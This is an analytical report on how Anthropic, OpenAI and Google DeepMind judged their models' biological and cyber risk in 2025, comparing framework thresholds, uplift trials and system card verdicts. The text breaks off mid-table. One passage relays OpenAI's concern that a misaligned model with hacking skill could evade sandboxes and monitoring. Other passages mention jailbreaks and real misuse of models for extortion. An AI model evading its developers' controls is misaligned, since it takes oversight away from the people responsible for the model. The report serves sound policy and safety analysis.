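# What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in 2025 about their models' biological and cyber capabilities

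## What does it mean to say that cyber overtook biology as the nearer risk?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test whether those models could help someone cause large-scale harm. The fields they test include biology, because a model might help a person make a dangerous pathogen, and cyber, because a model might help a person break into computer systems or do so itself with little human help. In 2025, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) all published assessments of how close their models had come to a dangerous level of capability in each field.

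In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new limits on use that covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN, a category in which biology matters most). In June OpenAI executives predicted, in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, that successors to the company's o3 model would reach a high level of biological risk, and in July OpenAI turned on biology safeguards for ChatGPT agent. Neither company took a comparable step for hacking. But on 10 December OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels of cybersecurity capability". Google DeepMind's first warning of the year had been about cyber. Either hacking overtook biology as the nearer risk during 2025, or the companies' announcements did not follow the order in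 which the risks arose.

### The documents and their terms

A safety framework is a document in which a developer commits in advance to taking certain actions if its models become dangerous. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Each sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and the more severe Critical. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. At Anthropic, the thresholds that mattered in 2025 led to a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.

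Much of this depends on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful compared with what they could do without it. A chatbot that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. This is why Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 measures at extended help with a whole weapons project and did not try to hide single facts that anyone can look up. It also matters who gets the uplift. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that the company was worried about novices copying what experts already know how to do, and not yet about wholly new biological threats.

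Developers publish their test results in a system card (some call it a model card), the report that comes out with a model. These cards and frameworks are the main public record of what the companies believe, mostly for want of anything better. In SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an essay of mid-2026, the biosecurity group complained that outside testers' access still varied from one developer to the next, that companies often set the scope of the testing themselves, and that nothing obliged them to act on the findings. The verdicts also carry a price, which a remark in an interview does not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, put the cost of running the filters that block bioweapon-related outputs at close to 5% of all the computing spent on answering users, for some models. A company that pays this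 for a verdict probably means it. (It also has a reason to put the verdict off, so silence tells outsiders less than an announcement does.)

### The ladder of verdicts

A verdict can take four forms.

| Verdict | What the developer claims |
|---|---|
| Below the threshold | The model falls short of the dangerous level, with room to spare. |
| Alert | The model has passed a lower mark, which warns that it may soon reach the threshold. Google DeepMind gives this mark a formal name, the alert threshold. |
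| Cannot rule out | The developer has not found that the model reached the threshold, but cannot show that it is safely below either, and applies the safeguards anyway. This is a precautionary classification. |
| Reached | The developer has found that the model is at the dangerous level. |

Anthropic's verdict on Claude Opus 4 was "cannot rule out", which is the verdict that people most often misread. The Responsible Scaling Policy requires the stricter protections when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and that it might remove the protections if further tests came out well. It had been able to say "below" for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic was less confident that Opus 4 was safe, but it had not found that the model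 could help build a weapon.

Forecasts do not belong on the ladder. OpenAI's June statement about biology and its December statement about cyber both concerned models it had yet to release. Press coverage tends to make such statements sound more certain. For example, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) uses "likely" where OpenAI's own post uses "could". The two forecasts are still worth comparing because they come from the same company, use the same framework, and concern the same level, High. The biology forecast came almost six months before the cyber one.

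### The claim, and what "nearer" leaves open

The claim is that by the end of 2025 AI models were closer to giving people serious help with cyberattacks than with biological weapons, and that the reverse was true earlier in the year. It is wrong if biology was still closer in December, or if cyber had been closer all along. Nobody seems to have published the claim in this form. The most similar statements date mostly from 2026 and describe how the two risks stood by then, with little about when, or whether, the order changed.

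The claim is about how soon a danger may arrive, not how bad it would be. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost every AI leader its reporters ask in private names a killer pathogen as the worst fear, and it calls that outcome plausible but unlikely. Cyber could still be the nearer risk, because the leaders are judging severity. But the claim is incomplete unless it specifies the size of the harm, since that can change which risk is nearer. If the harm is criminals using a chatbot to steal data, it had arrived by the summer of 2025. If it is a million deaths, hacking may never cause it, and biology could be the nearer danger even if it is years away.

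### Three readings of imminence

On the most literal reading, the claim means that models triggered developers' cyber thresholds before their biology thresholds, which the dated verdicts in system cards could confirm or refute. At Anthropic and OpenAI the opposite happened. But the order depends on where each company set its thresholds and how hard it looked for each risk. Anthropic said that its policy on misuse focused on "the most dangerous categories of weapons", by which it meant CBRN. A company that sets most of its thresholds in one field is likely to see the first one triggered there. Anthropic's biology verdict in May 2025 was also only "cannot rule out", so it is a stretch to say that its model had reached the threshold.

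The claim could also mean that models were approaching the cyber threshold faster than the biology one. Test scores would have to show this. OpenAI reported in the December post that its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the solver must break into a test system and retrieve a hidden string, rose from 27% in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 76% in November (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max). If biology scores had risen just as steeply over those months, that would count against this version of the claim.

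Comparing the two risks is hard, partly because biology scores were already high. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes a virology test on which GPT-4o did better than 53% of the experts and o3, released about a year later, scored at the 95th percentile. A model that already beats nearly all the experts has little room to improve on that scale, so flat scores in late 2025 would not mean that the danger had stopped growing. Safeguards can also lower scores. SecureBio's index of models' biological abilities still rises overall, but SecureBio found that some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers had trained them to refuse risky questions. Finally, cyber could be catching up quickly and still be behind biology.

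Finally, the claim could mean that people were already using the models for cyberattacks but not for biological attacks. The documented cases clearly support this reading. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI-led cyberattacks, unlike biological ones, "have actually happened in the wild", some of them large and some for state espionage. A biological attack in which a model had played a real part would refute the claim, but he knew of none.

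That absence proves less than it seems to. Criminals attack computers every day, so any tool that helps them will show up in the record within weeks, whereas very few people have ever tried to cause an epidemic. Amodei himself would bet against biological attacks following as soon as they become widely possible. He suspects that most disturbed individuals lack the patience for a project that takes months, even with a model guiding them. If he is right, models could pass the dangerous level in biology without an attack following for some time. So although reported misuse is good evidence of which harm came first, it is poor evidence of which dangerous capability models gained first.

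### Who says that cyber is nearer

Sella Nevo, who directs the Center on AI, Security, and Technology at RAND, an American research institute, has come closest to stating the claim. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview of 23 July, he said, "The most imminent risk, even if it's not the worst-case scenario, is cyberattacks." He argued that hacking abilities had improved rapidly and would keep improving, and that attackers would probably benefit before defenders caught up. He expected that models able to compromise a whole business network without a skilled person directing them might spread widely within a year. But he did not describe biology as far behind. He said that models could already work with remote laboratories from start to finish without people, and were getting closer to synthesising pathogens on their own.

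SecureBio went further and put the two fields in a sequence, under the heading "AI cyber capabilities came first". This is something of a concession from a group that focuses on biological risk, although it also sets up the warning that biology comes next. SecureBio explained that a model can find a flaw, write code to exploit it and use that code without leaving the digital world, while biological harm requires materials, equipment and a person to do the physical work. It also argued that experts had a fairly well-defined idea of what a dangerous hacking model would look like, whereas biological danger is more likely to grow along a spectrum of uplift, with no single clear line. The first argument gives a reason for cyber risk to arrive sooner, but the second suggests that cyber may look nearer partly because people can more easily tell when a model has become dangerous.

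Amodei has described biology as the more severe risk and cyber as the nearer one. In January 2026 he called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about" and gave two reasons for focusing on it: cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people, and defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them. Both reasons concern severity rather than timing. By June, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how good a model could be at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei treated the cyber risks as present and wrote that "biological risks may soon follow". Anthropic's proposal for legislation, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, puts the risks in the same order, saying that biological weapons "could become" easier to develop and that models "can now" find critical flaws in software.

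Statements from 2025 are scarcer. In December Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said that cyberattacks on energy and water systems were "probably almost already happening now", though perhaps not yet with very sophisticated AI. He called this "the most obvious vulnerable vector", according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). Two months later the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint safety body, chose cyber for its first report on applying safety frameworks to a single field of risk, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Later in 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States and four English-speaking partners, warned that for AI in cyber security "the timeline is not years, it is months", as Computer Weekly reported. These statements show that attention had turned to cyber, but none of them compares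 it with biology.

### Who disputes it

Hardly anyone argues outright that biology was the nearer danger, as opposed to the worse one. The best argument that it was nearer is that the relevant knowledge had already spread. AI Frontiers made this argument from the virology scores, and Amodei has written that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". If that estimate is right, biology was a present concern well before OpenAI's warning about cyber. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were more tentative in an open letter they signed in June 2026, which described "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode" (quoted in Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026).

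Other sceptics questioned the cyber half of the claim. Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* quoted two of them shortly after Anthropic disclosed in late August 2025 that criminals had used Claude for data theft and extortion. John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI noted that NotPetya, possibly the costliest cyberattack in history, did about $10 billion of harm, and that very large attacks more usually cost hundreds of millions. He also thought that breaking into the most secure systems required close to human-level general intelligence. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, said that early attempts to set an AI loose on a network had produced results that "aren't great", and that defenders gain more in the long run because they can fix the flaws they find.

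Schneier's evidence was out of date by the following July, when Nevo gave his interview, because a frontier model had just hacked an outside company on its own. Halstead's point about damage has held up better, but it concerns how severe cyberattacks can be, so it counts against the claim only if "serious" means catastrophic.

Other sources do not rank the two risks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned in April 2026 of a "world-shaking cyberattack" within the year, but in the same interview he named both cyberattacks and biological threats as the most immediate risks, according to LatestLY. A survey of 272 researchers by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Axios reported in July 2026, does not separate them either. It defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*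 (2026) gives a figure of 21%, apparently from the same survey, for a category that combines cyberattacks with the development of weapons, including biological ones.

Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI and now advises Anthropic, has given a reason for not separating cyber from biology. In an interview that AlterNet reported, he said he saw the current models as "generally capable" rather than as specialists in cyber, since they could do expert work in biology too. If he is right, one underlying ability is improving, and it shows up first where there are the fewest practical obstacles. Attacking software involves fewer obstacles than laboratory work, so cyber could be the nearer harm even if the models were never any better at hacking than at biology.

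## How did the three companies define a dangerous level in each field?

If one general ability lies behind both risks, the order of the warnings depends heavily on where each company set its thresholds. The thresholds for 2025 are in four documents. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April. Version 2 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) applied to Google DeepMind from 4 February, and version 3 (2025) replaced it on 22 September.

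Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its safeguards, so all three companies promise tighter security for the weights as their models become more dangerous. Google grades this security on a scale from RAND. It recommends level 2 for both biology and cyber, and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Google also requires a safety case, a checkable argument that the safeguards have reduced a risk to an appropriate level.

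| Threshold | Who gets the help | To do what | Compared with | Duty once reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons" | Not in the short definition; safeguards are judged against "other available tools" | ASL-3 safeguards and security |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams | Develop weapons, for example by "novel weapons design" | Not given | Probably ASL-4, which Anthropic had yet to spell out |
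| Anthropic, cyber operations (no threshold) | Not given | "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | Not given | Testing and expert advice only |
| OpenAI, biology, High | A "novice" with basic relevant training | "create known biological or chemical threats" | Tools available in 2021 | Safeguards against misuse before release; tighter security |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | An expert, or nobody (the model works alone) | Develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a regulated or novel threat unaided | Not given | Halt development until safeguards exist on paper |
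| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not given | Automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the finding and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | "existing bottlenecks" | As for biology, plus safeguards against the model itself |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Not given | Break into many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devise new kinds of attack from a general goal | Not given | Halt development until safeguards exist on paper |
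| Google, version 2, CBRN uplift 1 | "a low-resourced actor" | "cause a mass casualty event" | No generative AI | Approved safety case before general release |
| Google, version 2, Cyber autonomy 1 | Not given | "drastically reduce the cost" of attacks on weakly defended organisations | Not given | Same |
| Google, version 2, Cyber uplift 1 | Not given | Make high-impact attacks cheaper by "an order of magnitude or more" | AI tools of 2024 | Same |
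| Google, version 3, CBRN uplift 1 | "low to medium resourced actors" | Cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No generative AI | Approved safety case before any external release |
| Google, version 3, Cyber uplift 1 | Not given | Cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" through high-impact attacks | No generative AI | Same |

The second column shows the main difference between the fields. In biology, all three companies describe a person, usually somebody with little training or money. Their cyber definitions describe the attack rather than a person, based on how well defended the target is, how much of the work the model can do alone, and how much money the model saves.

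The companies also used different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Any help the model adds beyond those tools therefore counts as uplift, even if free chatbots now add the same. Google's version 2 also measured biological uplift against a world without generative AI, but it measured Cyber uplift 1 against the AI tools of 2024, so a new model had to add more than those tools did to reach that cyber level.

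Companies tend to leave out these details when they address the public. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the 18 June post that announced the expected rise to High, describes the level in a footnote as "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training". This description omits the 2021 baseline and the restriction to known threats. Someone who read only the post could reasonably have thought OpenAI was comparing its next model with an ordinary web search in 2025, which would be a harder test to meet.

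### The cyber threshold that Anthropic did not set

Anthropic's policy has two tables of dangerous capabilities. The first covers CBRN weapons and automated AI research, and gives each threshold and the safeguards it requires. The second covers only cyber operations, and has the heading "Ongoing Assessment" in place of the safeguards. Anthropic wrote that for capabilities in the second table, "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present". So in 2025 Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold for its models to cross.

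The company made fairly weak promises instead. It would consult experts on how far models could help attackers and defenders, test its models, and record any notable results alongside its reports on the formal thresholds. It would consider giving some users access before others, or releasing models with strong hacking abilities in phases. It hoped to publish updates about every six months. But the testing could take place "either pre- or post-deployment", so it might come too late to delay a release.

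The larger difference is in the burden of proof. For CBRN, Anthropic had to show that a model lacked the necessary skills. It had to test versions without safety training, because attackers might steal the weights or bypass the model's refusals, and allow for improvements that outsiders could make later. If it could not rule out those skills, it had to apply ASL-3 safeguards, as it did for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic warned in a footnote that there might be "a substantial period" in which it could not rule out the threshold even though its models were not demonstrably close to it. Anthropic had no such requirement for cyber, so doubt about a model's hacking ability did not trigger stronger safeguards.

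The Frontier Model Forum includes Anthropic's cyber entry in its table of member companies' cyber thresholds. It copies the entry word for word but leaves out that no safeguards depend on it. Anyone comparing companies from that table would conclude that Anthropic had a cyber threshold much like OpenAI's.

On 31 March 2025, Anthropic released version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which added a second CBRN threshold, covering state weapons programmes, and split the threshold for AI research in two. The policy still had no threshold for cyber.

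Even the wording of CBRN-3 varied. The policy describes help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while a footnote in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report that accompanied the launch of Opus 4, describes help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. On a strict reading, a model that helped someone produce a weapon but not deploy it would meet the second definition but not the first. Anthropic probably did not intend to change the meaning, but the difference shows how much these definitions leave to judgement.

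### What each threshold obliges the company to do

ASL-3 requires Anthropic to show that people with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to consistently get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic must also quickly find and fix jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and protect the model's weights against most thieves, including criminal gangs and terrorist groups. It expects the security work to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees. If it cannot meet the standard, and no stopgap gives the same assurance, it has to withdraw the model.

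The package had limits. Earlier versions of the policy explicitly excused Anthropic only from defending against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect the month Opus 4 launched, excused it from defending against any sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who have or can request access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic also acknowledged that its real-time filters on Opus 4 conversations at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

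OpenAI formally requires more safeguards for cyber than for biology. A High rating in either field requires tighter security and safeguards against misuse before release. A High rating in cyber also requires safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI explained that a model that could hack and also work alone for long periods might get around the isolated environments and monitoring that confine it. The company could then lose track of every other risk too. Biological skills would not let a model evade its developer's controls in this way.

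OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, judges from test results and other evidence whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for more research if it is unsure. OpenAI may take precautions early, and says it will start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold. But unlike at Anthropic, doubt alone does not automatically trigger safeguards.

Google applies the same rules to both fields. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level and draws up a response plan. If the model reaches that level, a governance body must approve the safety case before release. Version 2 of Google's framework required this approval for general public releases, and version 3 extended the requirement to all external releases.

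Both OpenAI and Google left themselves room to take fewer precautions if a competitor does. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. Google may treat the existence of such a model as a reason to think its own release adds little danger.

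### From cheaper attacks to expected harm

Google rewrote its definitions in September. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says the company "sharpened" them to identify the threats that call for the strictest governance. If "sharpened" means easier to measure, I would dispute it for cyber, because version 2 contained a number, a tenfold saving, and version 3 contains none.

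The change lowered the threshold in one respect and raised it in another. In an invented example, an attack on a well-defended network costs $1 million without generative AI, $400,000 with the AI tools of 2024 and $100,000 with a new model. The new model cuts the cost fourfold compared with the 2024 tools, which is too little to reach Cyber uplift 1 in version 2. Version 3 uses a baseline of no generative AI, which makes the reduction tenfold, so the new threshold is lower in this respect.

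Version 3, however, uses expected harm instead of savings. The added expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the rise in each attempt's chance of success, times the damage from a success. Suppose that ten groups a year try to black out a region, that the model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 2%, and that a blackout costs $20 billion. The model then adds an average of a tenth of a blackout, or $2 billion in damage, a year. That may be too little to count as "additional expected harm at severe scale" if the added harm must itself be severe, but a much smaller rise in the odds would count if the harm only has to come from severe events. Google's definition includes no figure that would settle which reading is correct.

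A model can also meet the old definition without meeting the new one. It might make major attacks ten times cheaper than they were with 2024 tools, while defenders use the same model to fix vulnerabilities, so that expected harm hardly rises. In biology, version 2's threshold was a substantial increase in a poorly resourced person's ability to cause mass casualties. Version 3's threshold also depends on how many people would try, so a model could greatly increase ability but add little expected harm if very few would. However, version 3 also covers groups with medium resources, which version 2 left out.

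Google dropped Cyber autonomy 1. A model that cheaply automated break-ins at small, badly protected organisations would have reached a Critical Capability Level in August. In October, it would have reached one only if the total damage was severe. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) later added a lower, "tracked" level for CBRN attacks that would do "significant but not severe harm", but no equivalent for cyber.

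### One model under every definition

A hypothetical model doubles the chance that a biology graduate could make a known pathogen capable of mass casualties. It helps much less with using the pathogen, and it gives an expert no new knowledge. It can break into poorly defended small companies by itself, very cheaply, using publicly known flaws. Against well-defended networks, it can only assist a skilled team, with the fourfold saving described above. It does not discover new flaws.

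Under Anthropic's policy, the model would probably get ASL-3 for biology. The company could dispute whether doubling the odds is "significant" help and what "deploy" means, but it would struggle to show that the model was safely below CBRN-3. The model would not reach CBRN-4. Anthropic would include the model's hacking in a report, but it would have no other effect under the policy.

OpenAI would very likely rate the model High in biology, because the comparison is with a graduate using the tools of 2021. It would probably not rate the model High in cyber, since the targets the model attacks automatically are not "reasonably hardened" and it finds no vulnerabilities of its own. But OpenAI introduces those two examples with the word "including", so the Safety Advisory Group could decide that automating thousands of easy break-ins removes a bottleneck in some other way. The model would not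 reach the Critical level in either field.

Under version 2 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the model reaches CBRN uplift 1 and Cyber autonomy 1 but not Cyber uplift 1. Under version 3, the results in both fields depend on estimates of how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do, and the model might not reach any level.

So a model with these abilities would count as dangerous in biology under OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions. Under Google DeepMind's, it would count as dangerous in both fields, but perhaps in neither after September. If the model could also find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used business software, OpenAI would have good grounds to call it High in cyber, while Anthropic's formal position would not change.

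### Whether the bars are equally high

The companies' thresholds are higher for cyber than for biology when measured by the skill of the person helped. At OpenAI, a model that taught a science graduate to make a known pathogen would be rated High in biology, but teaching a similar graduate to break into small companies would not make it High in cyber.

The Frontier Model Forum found that a model typically reaches a cyber threshold if it significantly helps people with limited expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, or if it carries out whole attacks without human help. This description fits Amazon and Microsoft better than Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose definitions, as quoted by the Forum, do not mention the attacker's skill. Amazon's threshold concerns a "moderately skilled actor", for example someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, and is the closest in the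 industry to a cyber version of CBRN-3. The Forum also acknowledges that companies have not agreed on what counts as "significant" help or as good security in a target.

It is sensible to leave novices out of the cyber definitions because, as Google pointed out in version 2, people with limited expertise can already carry out harmful attacks on weakly defended organisations. A threshold set at that level would have captured something that was possible before the models arrived. Biology is different because a novice making a dangerous pathogen would be new.

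The biological and cyber thresholds are much closer when measured by harm. OpenAI defines severe harm the same way in every field, as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. One novice with the right pathogen might cause that much harm, but one with a stolen password almost certainly would not. Even the NotPetya cyberattack caused only about $10 billion in damage, less than a tenth of OpenAI's figure. To cause the same harm by hacking, a model has to make attacks far more numerous or break into important systems, which is roughly how OpenAI defines High capability in cyber. The comparison is still rough, because it sets one biological event against the combined damage of many cyberattacks. The Forum lists this problem as an open question, asking whether to count help to many novices or to a single attacker.

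### Why biology got stricter treatment

The companies' main argument was about how far defences could offset the danger. Anthropic justified ASL-3 for CBRN by arguing that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this kind of damage, while "there is no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". For cyber, it thought stricter safeguards might be unnecessary because defenders could use similar abilities. Google likewise wrote that defences against some CBRN threats are difficult to build, and it expected automated cyber-defence and social adaptation to offset part of the danger from hacking.

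Hacking skill is dual-use in an unusually direct way. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the ability to identify a vulnerability lets an attacker exploit it and lets a defender patch it first. A model that refuses to look for flaws therefore also fails the software maintainers who would fix them. Biology is dual-use too. OpenAI accepted that its safeguards would withhold laboratory detail from the general public, and planned to give vetted institutions fuller access. But giving a virologist a better answer does not directly protect the public, whereas a software patch protects everyone who installs it.

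Then there is the question of whether one can afford to learn from an accident. OpenAI wrote that it would not be acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. In its framework it warned that a new pathogen of the worst class could kill millions, with few safeguards available to society. Companies can restore most computer systems after an attack, at a price. (Hospitals and power grids are harder cases, and OpenAI does require severe cyber harm to be immediate or beyond remedy before it tracks the category at all.)

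However, the argument from defence is a forecast, and it suits companies that sell coding models. Google's version 2 says only that cyber defence "may improve". A patch doesn't protect a system until someone installs it, and Nevo's argument that attackers will benefit before defenders catch up applies to that interval. Like Amodei's reasons for focusing on biology, the argument from defence also concerns severity rather than timing.

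### The objection that the rules decided the order

A sceptic could use these differences in definition to challenge the view that biology came first in 2025. Anthropic had not defined a dangerous level for cyber, so it could not have reached a verdict of "cannot rule out" there, whatever its models could do. OpenAI had defined one, but perhaps set it too high. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critic's post on the forum LessWrong, said that the April revision had strengthened the biological thresholds but left the cyber ones "essentially unchanged", and that an old worry about High being set too high remained. Another post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, "especially for cyber", and noted that only cyber triggers safeguards against misalignment. A cyber threshold set too high would therefore delay those safeguards too.

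The pattern at Anthropic and Google DeepMind fits the objection. Anthropic had two thresholds for CBRN and none for cyber, and it raised its alarm over biology. Google DeepMind began the year with one threshold for CBRN and two for cyber, and it raised its first alarm over cyber. Three companies are too few to prove anything, but the pattern is highly suggestive.

OpenAI's record is the best reply to the critics. It had two levels in each field and used the same definition of severe harm and the same panel for both, yet it warned that it expected its models to reach High in biology almost six months before it issued a similar warning about cyber. A missing threshold cannot explain that gap. A higher threshold for cyber might, but if a cyberattack has to be more sophisticated than a biological one to do the same damage, the cyber threshold should require more skill. The critics would need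 to show that models below High in cyber could already cause harm on that scale, and nobody had shown that in 2025.

The missing cyber threshold was arguably itself a judgement about risk. Anthropic called its thresholds its "current understanding of the most pressing catastrophic risks", and said that it had drawn on commissioned research, domain experts and forecasters. This is some evidence that informed people were more worried about biology, but weak evidence about which danger they expected first, because "pressing" can mean either imminent or severe, and Anthropic's reasons were mostly about severity. The order of its formal verdicts therefore does not show which ability its models acquired first, and one has to look at their test results for that.

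## What did Anthropic conclude about its models?

During 2025 Anthropic never found that a Claude model had reached a dangerous level in biology or cyber. In February it judged its models to be below the biology threshold, but from May through the end of the year it said it could not rule out that its strongest models had reached it. In cyber, Anthropic reported better scores with almost every release, but it had no threshold above which it would have to add safeguards.

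| Model (2025) | Safeguards | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February) | ASL-2 | Sufficiently far below ASL-3 | Some gains, few successes on medium-difficulty tasks |
| Claude Opus 4 (May) | ASL-3 | Cannot rule out ASL-3; ASL-4 ruled out | No catastrophically risky abilities |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May) | ASL-2 | Below ASL-3 | No catastrophically risky abilities |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August) | ASL-3 | Precaution kept; below ASL-4 | Incremental gains |
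| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) | ASL-3 | Cannot rule out ASL-3; below ASL-4 | Meaningful gains; well below ASL-4 |

### How "below" became "cannot rule out"

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2, the baseline protections that all earlier Claude models had. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes several rounds of argument between the team that tests models and a second team that criticises the tests, because the first results were hard to interpret. Some outside experts thought the model made too many critical errors to guide anyone through a whole weapons project, while others saw notable improvement in parts of its knowledge. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the ASL-3 threshold, but warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 protections.

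Anthropic then decided to put the stronger protections on its next top model whether or not tests showed they were necessary. It said it wanted the protections ready before they were required and expected to need practice running them. The date of the ASL-3 activation therefore partly reflects this decision, which Anthropic made before it had finished testing Opus 4.

The tests still mattered, because the policy required the stronger protections unless Anthropic could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 divides the tests into two kinds. Any dangerous model should pass a "rule-out" test, so a model that fails one is probably safe. Passing a "rule-in" test would show that a model has crossed the threshold, but these tests are harder to build and usually involve trials with people. Anthropic concentrated on rule-out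 tests. Passing one doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but it removes one reason for thinking the model is safe.

The testers tried versions of each model from several stages of training, including some without safety training, and reported the highest score that any version achieved. The second team criticised their report. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive then concluded that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough to need ASL-3, but they could not rule out that Opus 4 had. Both models went through the process in the same month and only Opus 4 received new safeguards, so Anthropic was not simply adding safeguards to every new model.

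### The trial of planning for a weapon

Anthropic gave the most weight to a controlled trial in which people who were not weapons experts tried to plan how someone might acquire a biological weapon. It recruited participants through the contractors Sepal AI and Mercor and put them in groups of 8 to 10. They had up to two days to write a detailed plan. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

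The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated the uplift by dividing each assisted score by the control score, and got 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It considered an uplift of 2.8 or less acceptable and an uplift of 5 or more a significant additional risk.

Read literally, then, Opus 4 came out on the acceptable side. Anthropic wrote that the result was nonetheless too close for it to rule out ASL-3, and the arithmetic supports this. With the control group at 25%, the Opus 4 group would have reached a ratio of 2.8 by scoring 70%, only seven points higher than it did, and Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either way on both averages. (Nobody could have reached a ratio of 5, since a perfect plan would have scored only four times the control group's average. Anthropic had a second criterion,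 based on raw scores, for that case.)

Sonnet 3.7 had gone through an earlier version of the trial, in which participants, some of them Anthropic employees, had 12 hours over two days. In the February card, Anthropic reported that outside participants scored 24% without the model and 50% with it, while employees scored 27% and 57%, an uplift of about 2.1. One employee scored 91%. By May, Deloitte had revised its grading and Sonnet 3.7's uplift had fallen to 1.53, a drop of more than a quarter with no change to the model. Using the revised grading throughout gives a fairer comparison, in which uplift rose from 1.53 to 2.53 in about three months.

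Every participant in the May trial made at least one critical failure, an error serious enough to make the plan fail. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported in September that the Opus 4 group made substantially fewer of these errors than the control group. A 2023 experiment with a similar design had found no statistically significant difference between plans written with chatbots and plans written with the internet alone. Anthropic presented its result as an update to that finding and attributed the change to better models.

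Few outsiders could compare the result with anything else. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed seven AI companies for *Human uplift trials* (2025) and credited only Anthropic with such a trial.

### Other evidence on biology

The remaining tests pulled in different directions. Here are those for which Anthropic gave both a score and a level of concern.

| Test | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Level of concern |
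|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition trial, uplift | 1.70 | 2.53 | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant risk from 5 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.55 | 0.83 | Safe below 0.5; dangerous above 0.8 |
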